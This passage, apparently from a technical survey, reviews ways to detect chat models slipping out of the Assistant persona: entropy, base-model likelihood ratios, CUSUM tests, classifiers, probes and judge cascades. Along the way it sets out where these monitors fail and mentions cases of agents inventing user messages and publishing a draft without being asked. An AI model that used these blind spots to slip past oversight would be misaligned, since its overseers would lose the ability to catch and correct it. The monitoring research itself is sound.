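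### Entropy and the branching factor

If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the next-token entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃ + …).

Entropy is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. A model that is certain of the next token has an entropy of 0. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39 nats. If one token has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17 nats.

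The branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy and can be read as the effective number of plausible next tokens. A two-token text with the last two entropies above would have an average entropy of 0.78 and a branching factor of about 2.2.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared base and chat models from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Each model wrote 50 responses per prompt, on tasks that included exam questions, news articles and short stories. Post-training reduced the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, by a factor of 2 to 5 overall. The reduction was larger at the start of the response, in one case from about 12 to 1.2. Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or prompt complexity did.

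*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) also reports a lower branching factor after instruction tuning in all 12 of its comparisons. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, instruction tuning lowered the entropy of the answers in every pair of models measured.

One consequence is that chat models are bad at being random. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. They scored such failures by total variation distance, which is 0 when the answers match the requested distribution and 1 when the two have nothing in common. (The A and B example scores 0.30.) In all three model families they compared, the chat model did worse than its own base model:

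| Average distance from the requested distribution | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

In a fourth family, OLMo 2, the distance grew at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.44 at the end. More training alone doesn't seem to cause this, since a version of Qwen2.5 with much more pre-training on code scored 0.17, slightly better than the base model.

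A monitor might be able to use this weakness. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. Software could add the same request to a copy of a live conversation, much as Ding and colleagues did with their questions about programming languages, and check the probabilities of the possible answers. If a model that normally favors one number spread its probability over dozens, it might have slipped out of the Assistant persona. But the request itself could pull the model back into that persona, and there seems to be no published test of the idea.

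### The entropy of a model that has slipped

G. and Lindsey provide the most relevant measurements. The chat version of Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats when processing its own replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text with no chat template. These medians correspond to 1.02 and 5.7 effective tokens, and the two entropy distributions barely overlapped.

The margin for detecting base-model-like generation may be smaller than this, because a slipped model would be writing the document itself, and models have lower entropy on their own text. G. and Lindsey measured this effect separately, using replies by several models to the same prompts. The difference in entropy between a model's own text and other models' text was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for the largest models and almost zero for models of about two billion parameters. The difference could be larger for human web text, which is less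 familiar to a model than another chatbot's reply. Still, a document the model wrote itself would probably have noticeably higher entropy than a normal reply.

Entropy is less promising for detecting persona drift. In the same study, Llama's entropy was lowest when it processed text it had written as the default Assistant. It was only slightly higher when Llama was playing another character and processed text it had written as that character. A model that has drifted into another persona may therefore be almost as certain of its next word as it was before.

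The evidence is harder to interpret for invented user messages. All five chat models tested had higher entropy on the user's turns than on their own. However, a small Qwen model wrote the user's turns, so the difference may reflect the speaker's role, who wrote the text, or both.

Entropy also changes over the course of a normal reply. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor tends to fall as a model writes. To find out why, they replaced the beginning of the text with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added its own words. This happened in both base and chat models, so the decline comes mostly from the model conditioning on its own text.

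A slip might therefore produce a brief rise in entropy, followed by a decline as the new document becomes predictable from its opening. In agents, a monitor that looked for this rise would raise false alarms, because surprising information from outside has the same effect. When Yang and colleagues told a model partway through a task that an event had ruined part of its plan, the branching factor was higher than when they told it that all was going well. The effect was smaller in heavily post-trained models.

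### Text that a high-entropy alarm misses

Some base-model-like text has very low entropy. Once a model has written the first lines of a memorised software licence, it can predict the rest almost word for word. An alarm for high entropy would therefore miss memorised training data like the text gpt-3.5-turbo produced when it diverged. It would also miss a model that keeps repeating a sentence, because each repetition makes the next one more certain. Notebook metadata might go unnoticed too, because it is formulaic.

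A low-entropy alarm would not solve this, because the median entropy of ordinary replies in the Llama example is already 0.02 nats, which leaves almost no room below it.

Another tempting approach is to check whether the tokens the model chooses are less likely than its entropy would suggest. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, explain why this fails. The score for a chosen token w is

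D = log p(w) + H.

The model chooses token 1 with probability p₁, token 2 with probability p₂ and so on. The average of log p(w) is therefore p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …, which equals −H. So the average of D is zero whatever the model is writing, as long as it samples from its own probabilities. In a confident loop, D is close to zero at every token because both of its terms are close to zero.

Ettifouri and colleagues tested a D-based monitor on artificial token sequences, and it flagged 63% of the healthy ones but only 42% of the loops. Their replacement score adds an explicit measure of repeated text, and it flagged all the loops and none of the healthy sequences. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives the same derivation, and its monitor uses the log-probability as only one of several features. Measuring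 repetition wouldn't help detect a memorised licence, though, because the text of a licence needn't be repetitive.

D fails because both of its terms come from the same model, so the prediction and the outcome change together when that model changes. A monitor based on likelihood therefore needs a second model for comparison, and the base model is the obvious choice.

### How often base and chat models disagree

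Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared chat models with their base models one token at a time. The chat model answered a question, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and ranked every possible next token by the base model's probability. The base rank is the position of the chat model's chosen token in this ranking. They called a position unshifted if the base rank was 1, marginal if 2 or 3, and shifted if above 3.

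Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of Llama 2's tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". Factual words were mostly unshifted. In an answer about the Chihuahua, for example, the base model also ranked the breed's name and weight first. The two models' probabilities became more alike as the answer went on, presumably because the earlier words gave the base model more context for what kind of text to continue.

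A chat model and its base model tend to disagree on the next token where the base model is uncertain. In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B on school maths problems. At positions where the base version's most likely token had a probability below 10%, the chat version's most likely token was different more than 90% of the time.

These are old models with fairly light post-training, and newer ones have gone through much more reinforcement learning. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They measured how much each version's next-token probabilities differed from the base model's using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to a maximum of log 2. On competition maths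 problems, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of tokens for one version and more than 98% for the other, whose training method was more restrictive. The differences were concentrated at the start of responses and, to a lesser extent, at the end.

So heavy reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily change most tokens. But these were maths models, not general assistants, and a version trained on example answers instead of with reinforcement learning differed from the base model at many more positions. Commercial chat models go through both kinds of training.

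A few tokens can still matter a great deal. When the base model chose about 29 tokens in each response, or roughly 5%, the more restrictively trained model's accuracy fell from 25.5% to below 8.3%, about the base model's level. A short slip out of the assistant persona could do similar damage.

### Why the likelihood ratio shrinks

Base rank ignores how strongly the models disagree. The log-likelihood ratio includes this. For a token y, it is

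r = log P(y) − log Q(y),

where P(y) is the probability the chat model gives to y and Q(y) is the probability its base model gives to y after the same text. A positive r means that the chat model considers the token more likely than the base model does.

One might expect r to become negative during a slip, on the grounds that base-like text should suit the base model better. That would be right if someone had pasted in text written by the base model. In a slip, however, the chat model is still choosing the tokens. It picks each token y with probability P(y), so the expected value of r is

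E[r] = P(y₁) log [P(y₁)/Q(y₁)] + P(y₂) log [P(y₂)/Q(y₂)] + …

This sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from Q to P, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and it is never negative. The proof uses the fact that log x is at most x − 1 for any positive x. Flipping the fractions gives

−E[r] = P(y₁) log [Q(y₁)/P(y₁)] + P(y₂) log [Q(y₂)/P(y₂)] + …
≤ [Q(y₁) − P(y₁)] + [Q(y₂) − P(y₂)] + …
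≤ 0,

because the P values add up to 1 and the Q values to at most 1. The result is exactly zero only if the two models give identical probabilities. If a slip makes the chat model behave more like its base model, the average of r therefore shrinks towards zero and doesn't change sign.

Suppose, for illustration, that only two tokens are possible. The base model gives each a probability of 0.5, while the chat model normally gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then r is 0.59 when the chat model chooses the first token and −1.61 when it chooses the second, and the average is

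0.9 × 0.59 + 0.1 × (−1.61) = 0.37.

If a slip changes the chat model's probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, the two values of r become 0.10 and −0.11, and the average falls to 0.005. Negative values occur with or without a slip, so a monitor can't treat a single one as an alarm.

In practice, the average is unlikely to fall to zero, because some of the Assistant's preferences may persist after the slip, as in the coin-toss test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The base model also processes the same conversation, including role markers that it may never have seen in pre-training. If those markers distort its predictions, r could stay high even while the chat model is continuing a document. Replacing them with plain labels such as "User:" might help.

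The derivation doesn't show how persona drift would affect r. A chat model playing a mystic could be just as far from its base model as it was when playing the Assistant. But after several mystical replies, the base model would assign a higher probability to another one, so r might fall.

Invented user messages may be easier to detect. Post-training usually covers only the assistant's side of a conversation, so a chat model's predictions about user text may have stayed closer to the base model's. If so, r would fall when the model starts writing the user's part, although the message might be too short for a monitor to detect the drop.

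### A sequential test

Since individual values of r are noisy, a monitor has to combine many of them. CUSUM (cumulative sum) does this by adding up evidence of a change and never letting the total fall below zero. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) attributes CUSUM to Page (1954) and applies it to entropy to find when a reasoning model becomes confident.

For r, take some invented numbers. Suppose r averages 0.20 in normal replies and 0.02 after a slip. The total S starts at 0, and after each token it becomes

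S = max(0, previous S + 0.11 − r).

The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches 4.5. The constant 0.11 is the midpoint between the averages for normal text (0.20) and text after a slip (0.02). Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, calls the midpoint the textbook choice. In normal text, each token changes S by 0.11 − 0.20 = −0.09 on average, so S keeps returning to zero. After a slip, each token adds 0.11 − 0.02 = 0.09 on average, so S reaches 4.5 after about 4.5 / 0.09 = 50 tokens.

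If S is 0 and the next three values of r are 0.02, −0.10 and 0.35, S rises to 0.09 and then 0.30, then falls to 0.06. Without the reset at zero, a long normal reply would build up a large negative total, which a slip would have to cancel before it could trigger the alarm.

A delay of fifty tokens, or a few sentences, might be acceptable for a chat, but it would be too long for the short message that led Claude Code to publish Dwyer's draft.

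An alarm level of 4.5 is also probably too low. Because the base model's probabilities add up to 1, the average of e^(−r) over normal text should be very close to 1. If r were normally distributed, its variance would then be twice its mean, so a mean of 0.20 would imply a standard deviation of about 0.63. If tokens were also independent, a standard approximation for CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 180 tokens at this level. Raising the level to 18 would reduce false alarms to less than one per 100,000 tokens, but would increase the average delay to 200 tokens. Real values of r aren't normally distributed, since most are near zero and a few are large, so a developer would have to set the level using real traffic.

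Itkin's results on hallucination, a different target, show how hard this kind of detection can be. Human annotators had marked hallucinated passages in 943 of 2,700 generated texts, and the detectors had to notice when the first passage began. In theory, the 33 measurements available at each token allowed an average delay of about 1.3 tokens, with one false alarm per 100 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens and caught fewer than a third of the passages. Counting missed passages, the effective delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Most of the advantage over a simple linear detector came from a better score for each token, and only about a quarter came from adding up evidence over time. A developer might therefore gain more by finding a cleaner signal than by refining the test applied to it.

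The constant in the formula also has to match the traffic. Ettifouri and colleagues used a similar test on a small reasoning model solving school maths problems. With a badly chosen baseline, it raised an alarm on 93% to 95% of responses. With a baseline taken from healthy responses, about 60% of its alarms were on responses that failed, compared with an overall failure rate of 38%.

### What else moves these scores

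Plain factual text is a problem for r because base and chat models mostly agree on it. Suppose r averages only 0.05 in a long, correct answer about the history of a town. In the invented test, S would rise by 0.06 per token and set off a false alarm after about 75 tokens. The two models' predictions also grow more similar during a normal answer, so false alarms are especially likely in long answers. A monitor could compare r with its usual value for the same kind of task and the same position in the reply. But where that usual value is already near zero, a slip can't lower r much further.

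Task and temperature both affect entropy. Temperature is a setting that makes a model's choices more random as it is raised. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor of base models was up to ten times that of chat models when the prompt was a random string. On science and maths exam questions at a temperature of 0.6, it was 1.31 for the base version of Llama 3 70B and 1.28 for the chat version, so an entropy alarm would have almost no difference to detect. G. and Lindsey found that at low temperatures the entropy of a base model falls as it writes, so the entropy of base-model-like text could gradually drop to that of a normal reply.

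Temperature can make r negative in normal text. The derivation assumes that the chat model samples from P. Suppose the chat model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the base model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. At a temperature of zero, the chat model always picks the first token. If the software calculates r from the original probabilities, it gets log(0.6/0.9) = −0.41 every time. The software should use the temperature-adjusted probabilities for the chat model and apply the same temperature to the base model. If it adjusted only the chat model, r would stay above zero even if the two models had become identical.

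Entropy takes almost no extra computation, since the model already computes the token probabilities. The log-likelihood ratio also requires the base model, which is normally as large as the chat model and needs its own memory. The base model can score several finished tokens at once, which is more efficient than generating them, but waiting for a batch delays the alarm.

A smaller base model would take less compute, but it would predict documents less well than a large one, so r might stay high after a slip. The average of r would still be a KL divergence and so never negative. Another option is to run a small chat model and its own base model on the large model's text and use the difference between their log-probabilities. This depends on small and large chat models having learned similar habits. Fei and colleagues found that at shifted positions in school maths answers, the large chat model's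 first choice was among the small one's top three 88% of the time for Gemma 2 and 83% for Llama 2, but only 38% for OLMo. Because neither small model wrote the text, the average difference isn't a KL divergence and can be negative.

Many developers can't compute r, for example because they use a closed model or an open one whose maker released only the chat version. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) found that some closed services return log-probabilities for the tokens they generate but can't score text that the user supplies, and that others return none. A customer of the first kind of service could estimate entropy from the few most likely tokens, but this leaves out the many unlikely tokens, where much of a base model's extra entropy may lie. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, the measured drop in the branching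 factor was generally larger when the calculation included the top 5,000 tokens instead of the top 100.

### The nearest tests

No published study appears to have tested entropy, base rank or the log-likelihood ratio as a detector of slips from the assistant persona. Likelihoods can, however, reveal very small permanent changes to a model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) detected a single step of fine-tuning by comparing average log-probabilities for a single output token over time. They wanted to know whether a provider had changed the model behind a service, and could compare responses to the same request before and after the change. A slip, however, happens once, in a conversation that may never occur again.

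The closest test of the ratio itself is in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which used the likelihood ratio between a base model and its fine-tuned version to detect text from outside the subject of the fine-tuning. With Llama 2 13B fine-tuned on newsgroup posts, the ratio separated those posts from film reviews almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. The fine-tuned model's likelihood alone scored between 0.01 and 0.77, depending on the set of reviews. However, people had written all of these texts, so the ratio could change sign, which it wouldn't do on average in a slip.

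Zhang and colleagues also tested answers that the fine-tuned models wrote themselves, which is closer to what a monitor would face. They gave a maths model and a law model general questions from three datasets and scored the probability of each answer given the question. The maths model's scores separated its answers to general questions from its answers to maths problems, with AUCs of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.99. For the law model, the AUCs were 0.39, 0.13 and less than 0.01. An AUC below 0.01 means that the ratio separated the two groups almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction.

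Length may be part of the reason. The researchers used the probability of the whole answer. Because r is positive on average in text a model writes itself, the total r tends to grow with every token. A long answer to an unfamiliar question could therefore score as more typical of the fine-tuned model than a short answer to a familiar one. A test on slips should use the average r per token and compare replies at the same position and on similar tasks. It could reuse the documents and replies that a developer would collect to train a probe for document continuation.

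## Text classifiers, cascades and the cost of running a monitor

A text-only monitor doesn't need token probabilities or activations, so it works on any model, including a closed one. The simplest kind searches for a few strings, and the most capable uses a second language model to judge each reply. Running a judge on every reply takes a lot of compute, so developers with access to activations often use a probe that needs little compute to select which cases to send to the judge.

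### Rules for stray text

A search for "Human:" at the start of a line would have flagged the messages that Claude Code wrote to itself in Young's unattended loops. Software can run the search as each token arrives and stop the model before it finishes the invented message. The search would also flag an interview transcript that the user had asked for, and it would miss an invented message without a label. Software that receives the raw tokens can look for the special token that opens a user's turn, which is a clearer sign than the word "Human" because writing a transcript never requires it.

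Rules also help where software expects a fixed format. Ding and colleagues used a rule to check the replies in their single-command test. A developer could do the same whenever an agent must produce structured data, such as a JSON object with particular fields. A model that started continuing a web page instead would fail the check. Notebook files use JSON, so a model that produced notebook metadata might well produce valid JSON, but it would lack the right fields. A failed check could also be an ordinary formatting mistake, and free prose has no format to check.

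### Word counts and example sentences

Ding and colleagues wanted a measure of drift that didn't depend on a language model's judgement, so they converted each reply into six numbers:

- hedging phrases per 100 characters, such as "I don't have" or "as an AI"
- expressive phrases per 100 characters, such as "I love" or "my favorite"
- 1 if the reply commits to a choice, otherwise 0
- the number of em dashes
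- the number of blank lines between paragraphs
- the base-10 logarithm of the reply's length in characters

A reply counts as committing to a choice if it names something from a fixed list (which includes Python, Beethoven and chess), contains an expressive phrase and doesn't hedge. Under these rules, "I prefer Python" becomes (0, 6.7, 1, 0, 0, 1.18), and "I don't have preferences" becomes (4.2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.38).

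The researchers applied PCA to these features for 600 replies from their main coding session. The first component explained 35% of the variation, and the language-model judge had more often scored replies with high values on that component as drifted. This is good evidence that the judge was responding to a real change in the text. The researchers used the features to check the judge, not to raise alarms, so the result doesn't give a detection rate.

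The features suit the questions that Ding and colleagues asked, many of which were about preferences and experiences. They would be much less useful on ordinary traffic, where a correct bug fix, a page of notebook metadata and an invented "Yes, please commit" would probably all score zero for hedging, expression and commitment. The features might still show that a model had become more opinionated or long-winded over many replies, which is the mild kind of persona drift that Ding and colleagues measured.

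A monitor can also compare text with example sentences. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes a plugin for coding agents that does this without access to the model's internals. The examples, called anchors, come in two kinds. One positive anchor describes checking that a website works after deploying it, and one negative anchor describes putting a secret key into a file because the project is small. An embedding model, which converts text into a vector representing its meaning, processes the message and the anchors. The software then finds the three positive and three negative anchors most similar to the message. If all anchors have equal weight, the score is

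(average similarity to the three positive anchors) − (average similarity to the three negative anchors).

Suppose the positive similarities are 0.46, 0.44 and 0.42 and the negative ones are 0.52, 0.49 and 0.46. The score is 0.44 − 0.49 = −0.05, which is below the threshold of −0.032, so the plugin warns. It also warns if the similarity to any negative anchor reaches 0.538.

The wording of the anchors mattered more than the choice of embedding model. With abstract maxims such as "verify before claiming done", the AUC on 100 invented prompts was 0.51, about the same as guessing and below the 0.62 of a plain keyword search. Rewriting the anchors as first-person descriptions of tasks raised the AUC to 0.79. A better embedding model then raised it to 0.84, and ten more negative anchors raised it to 0.92. But Wang based those ten anchors on test prompts that the system had misclassified, so the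 last figure is too high. The paper's abstract gives an AUC of 0.83 on prompts from real sessions, but the section on that test has no results, only a note that they will follow.

A more basic problem for detecting slips is that Nautilus Compass scores the user's message before the model has replied. It may flag a request that resembles past trouble, but it doesn't score the reply, where a slip would occur.

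A developer could apply the same method to replies. Wang's results suggest that the negative anchors should be excerpts from real slips rather than descriptions such as "the model continues a document". With similar examples, the monitor might detect mystical monologues or notebook metadata. It would have trouble detecting a kind of slip that nobody had recorded, or a flattering reply whose only fault is that it isn't true.

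### Trained classifiers and language-model judges

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared probes with several text classifiers made from small language models. The task was to detect high-stakes conversations, such as those about medical or investment advice, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. To make the classifiers, they took language models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters, replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a label, and trained the whole model on labelled synthetic examples.

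GPT-4o wrote the examples, and words such as "minor" and "trivial" sometimes revealed the label. The researchers removed examples in which such words had too much influence on a classifier that only counted words. A classifier for slips would need similar care, because it could learn to rely on phrases such as "all rights reserved" to recognise documents. It should also take the user's request as input, since an article is a normal answer only if the user asked for one.

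A language-model judge can follow instructions without being trained for the task. McKenzie and colleagues gave their judges two possible verdicts on a conversation, high-stakes and low-stakes, and compared the probabilities each judge assigned to them. This produces a graded score even when the judge would have refused to discuss the conversation.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) asked their judges for a whole number from 0 to 100. The judges' instructions included 42 detailed questions about what counted as prohibited help with hacking. A judge for persona slips would need an equally careful policy, covering, for instance, whether the model may say it likes Python.

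Judges can catch slips that any word list would miss, such as an unrequested article or praise that contradicts the model's earlier criticism. However, a judge can't distinguish an invented user message from a real one unless the software marks which text the model generated.

The result also depends on the judge and the threshold. In one check by Ding and colleagues, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.75, but the judges agreed only moderately on the scores themselves (a kappa of 0.42), so a threshold set for one judge may not suit another.

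Alfano and colleagues describe a near miss. A user asked an agent to overwrite a company's billing data and presented this as routine offboarding. Kimi K3, a large open model serving as a judge, scored the request at 55, below its threshold of 63.

### From token scores to one alarm

Probes usually score every token, and the monitor has to combine these scores into one decision, a step called pooling. Most of the evidence on pooling comes from systems that detect misuse or high-stakes conversations, not slips from the assistant persona. Their detection rates don't apply to slips, but any monitor that scores each token also has to pool the scores, so it has the same problems with long text.

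The obvious rule is to raise an alarm when any token crosses the threshold. Suppose each normal token has an independent 0.1% chance of doing so by mistake. These small chances add up in the same way as the running risk in *TRACE*, so the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 tokens is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.37 = 63%.

To bring this down to 1% of responses, the rate per token would have to be about one in 100,000. In practice the errors aren't independent, because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores. If false alarms came in runs of ten tokens, the same 0.1% rate per token would affect about 10% of responses, which is still far too many for most services.

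Other kinds of pooling use more than one token. Suppose normal tokens score 0.05 and slipped tokens score 0.95. One 1,000-token response contains a 20-token slip, and another is normal except for a single stray token that scores 0.95.

| Pooling | Response with a 20-token slip | Response with one stray token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0.068 | 0.051 |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Highest average over any 20 tokens | 0.95 | 0.095 |

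The slip barely changes the mean, and the maximum doesn't separate it from the stray token. The windowed average separates the two well, but it would do worse if the window were much longer or shorter than the slip.

Attention pooling learns which tokens to count more heavily. If token j has score sⱼ and a learned relevance aⱼ, the pooled score is

(e^(a₁)s₁ + e^(a₂)s₂ + …) / (e^(a₁) + e^(a₂) + …).

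If the slipped tokens in the example have a relevance of 3 and all others have 0, each slipped token counts about 20 times as much as a normal one, and the pooled score is 0.31. But if the same slip occurs among 100,000 tokens, the normal ones outweigh it and the score falls to about 0.05. The calculation is easy to run live, since the software only has to keep two running totals and update them with each new token.

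In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on long inputs. The normal long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code. All but one of the probes in the table were trained only on short inputs.

| Monitor | Normal long inputs flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
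|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe, switched to maximum pooling | 44.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, highest window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

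The linear probe with mean pooling missed nearly every long attack. The ordinary attention probe missed most of them and flagged no normal long inputs, which contradicts the paper's description of it as raising too many alarms on long inputs. Maximum pooling caught every long attack but flagged 44% of normal long inputs. Attention within short windows avoided both problems. Training an attention probe on long inputs worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory.

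McKenzie and colleagues found almost the reverse. Their best probes used the mean or a weighted average over the whole conversation, while probes that used the maximum or a windowed average usually did worse. They suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its text, whereas an attack in a large block of code may occupy only a few lines.

Slips can be brief or gradual. An invented user message is short and has a clear beginning, so a short window suits it. Gradual persona drift may barely affect any single sentence, so an average over a longer stretch of text should work better. A developer could pool the same token scores both ways with little extra compute, but each alarm rule adds false alarms.

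Like the running risk in *TRACE*, a running maximum can never fall, so the alarm stays on even if the model recovers. Alfano and colleagues instead use a small recurrent network, which updates a fixed-size memory at each token and can lower its score. For example, when a user makes a harmful request and the model refuses, the score should rise during the request and fall during the refusal.

To learn this, the network needs labels for individual passages. The researchers trained matched probes, some on passage labels and others on one label per conversation, then scored how well each located harmful requests. The probes trained on passage labels scored 0.90 and those trained on conversation labels scored 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Anyone collecting examples of slips to train a monitor should therefore mark where each slip begins and ends.

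### The two-threshold rule

A cascade sends only some cases to an expensive judge. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, t₁ and t₂, on the probe's score:

- at or below t₁, treat the case as normal
- between t₁ and t₂, ask the judge
- at or above t₂, raise an alarm

With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, a score of 0.05 passes, a score of 0.95 raises an alarm and a score of 0.6 goes to the judge. If the judge sees a share p of cases, the average cost per case is

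cost of the probe + p × cost of the judge.

Suppose the judge uses 10,000 times as much compute as the probe and runs on 8% of cases. If one probe run is one unit, the average per case is 1 + 0.08 × 10,000 = 801 units, compared with 10,000 for using the judge every time. Nearly all of those 801 units go to the judge, so reducing the probe's compute would save almost nothing. A more accurate probe could save a lot by leaving fewer doubtful cases for the judge.

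In the tests on Gemini, the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the judges. When the probe passed about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can outperform Flash alone at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. Their error measure weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

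The saving is well established, but the gain in accuracy is less certain, because the uncertainty ranges of most settings overlap and the researchers chose the best settings using the test results. Using the judge more often than in the best setting made the results worse, because its verdict began to replace the probe's in cases where the probe was more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger and more expensive judge, did worse than Flash at every level of spending.

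McKenzie and colleagues instead ranked conversations by probe score, sent those nearest the median to the judge and averaged the two scores. If the judge handled 10% of cases, it would receive those between the 45th and 55th percentiles. This makes sense for their test sets, where half of the conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell between the two groups. It would fail for rare slips. If one response in 10,000 is a slip, the median response is normal and the doubtful cases are near the top of the ranking. A cascade for slips needs fixed thresholds or a rule that sends the highest-scoring responses to the judge.

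Their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1% per conversation, and the best language model caught 55%. They conclude that neither would work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. The probe can have a much higher false positive rate, however, when it is only a first stage that selects conversations for another model to check. One cascade matched a judge with 8 billion parameters while using it on only 40% of conversations. No cascade did better than the strongest judge, which had 70 billion parameters.

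The probe was also too sensitive to wording. It wrongly classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but classified it correctly when the researchers removed the word "emergency". A probe for persona slips might likewise flag a reply that only discusses mystics or copyright notices.

The judge can only catch slips that the probe passes on. If the probe passes on 95% of slips and the judge recognises 80% of those, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of all slips. The lower threshold therefore matters most for detection, and the judge mainly reduces false alarms.

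### A probe without a judge

Alfano and colleagues tried to make a probe accurate enough to work by itself. Their Iris Cyber Probe has about 350,000 parameters and reads one layer of Beam, an open model with 501 billion. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages from agents' conversations, some real and some written by an automated attacker.

The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it would flag at most 1% or 5% of harmless conversations in a separate validation set. The table shows the results on new conversations.

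| Monitor and setting | Harmful passages caught | Harmless passages flagged | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe, 1% | 65.0% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Iris Cyber Probe, 5% | 93.1% | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Kimi K3 as a judge, 1% | 27.7% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Kimi K3 as a judge, 5% | 72.7% | 7.2% | 5.9% |

At the 5% setting, the probe flagged about one in nine harmless passages. This rate can be higher than its rate for harmless conversations because most of the errors occurred in conversations that contained harm elsewhere. The probe flagged 21% of the harmless passages in those conversations, but 0.8% of passages in entirely harmless ones. When the researchers inspected the flagged passages, many seemed to contain harm that the labels had missed.

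The probe's lead over Kimi K3 was smaller for whole conversations, where the probe caught 94% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 caught 93%. The probe was mainly better at locating the harm within a conversation, which matters for slips because software has to remove a specific sentence or block a specific command. Even so, the probe raised its first alarm after the first harmful passage in 795 of the 2,828 harmful conversations, and it raised none in another 168.

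At the 1% setting, the probe caught 92% of harmful conversations from the synthetic attacks but only 73% of those from real use, so a monitor tested on staged slips may catch a smaller share of real ones. Training examples don't all have to come from the monitored model. A probe trained on conversations written by a DeepSeek model scored 0.897 on Beam's own conversations, compared with 0.926 for one trained on Beam's. Slips recorded from other models might therefore be useful for training, although a slipped model's activations may depend more on which model wrote the text.

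### Delay and throughput

The monitored model can keep writing while a judge reads and answers. If the model produces 50 tokens a second and the judge takes two seconds, the model writes another 100 tokens before the verdict arrives. The software can either withhold those tokens from the user or risk showing part of a slip. With an agent, a better option is to let it keep writing and delay only its actions. In Dwyer's case, a judge would have had until Claude Code published the draft to reach its verdict.

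A probe can score each token as the model generates it. Alfano and colleagues measured the slowdown by running Beam on four Nvidia B300 processors and releasing each token only after the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, sharing one of the four processors with the probe reduced output by 4.8%. The median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and the median time for a whole response rose by about 18%, from 3.16 to 3.72 seconds.

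Running the probe on a separate, fifth processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, and the median response took 3.50 seconds. But the system used five processors to do the work of four, so output per processor was about a fifth lower. A developer would have to decide whether the faster responses were worth the extra hardware.

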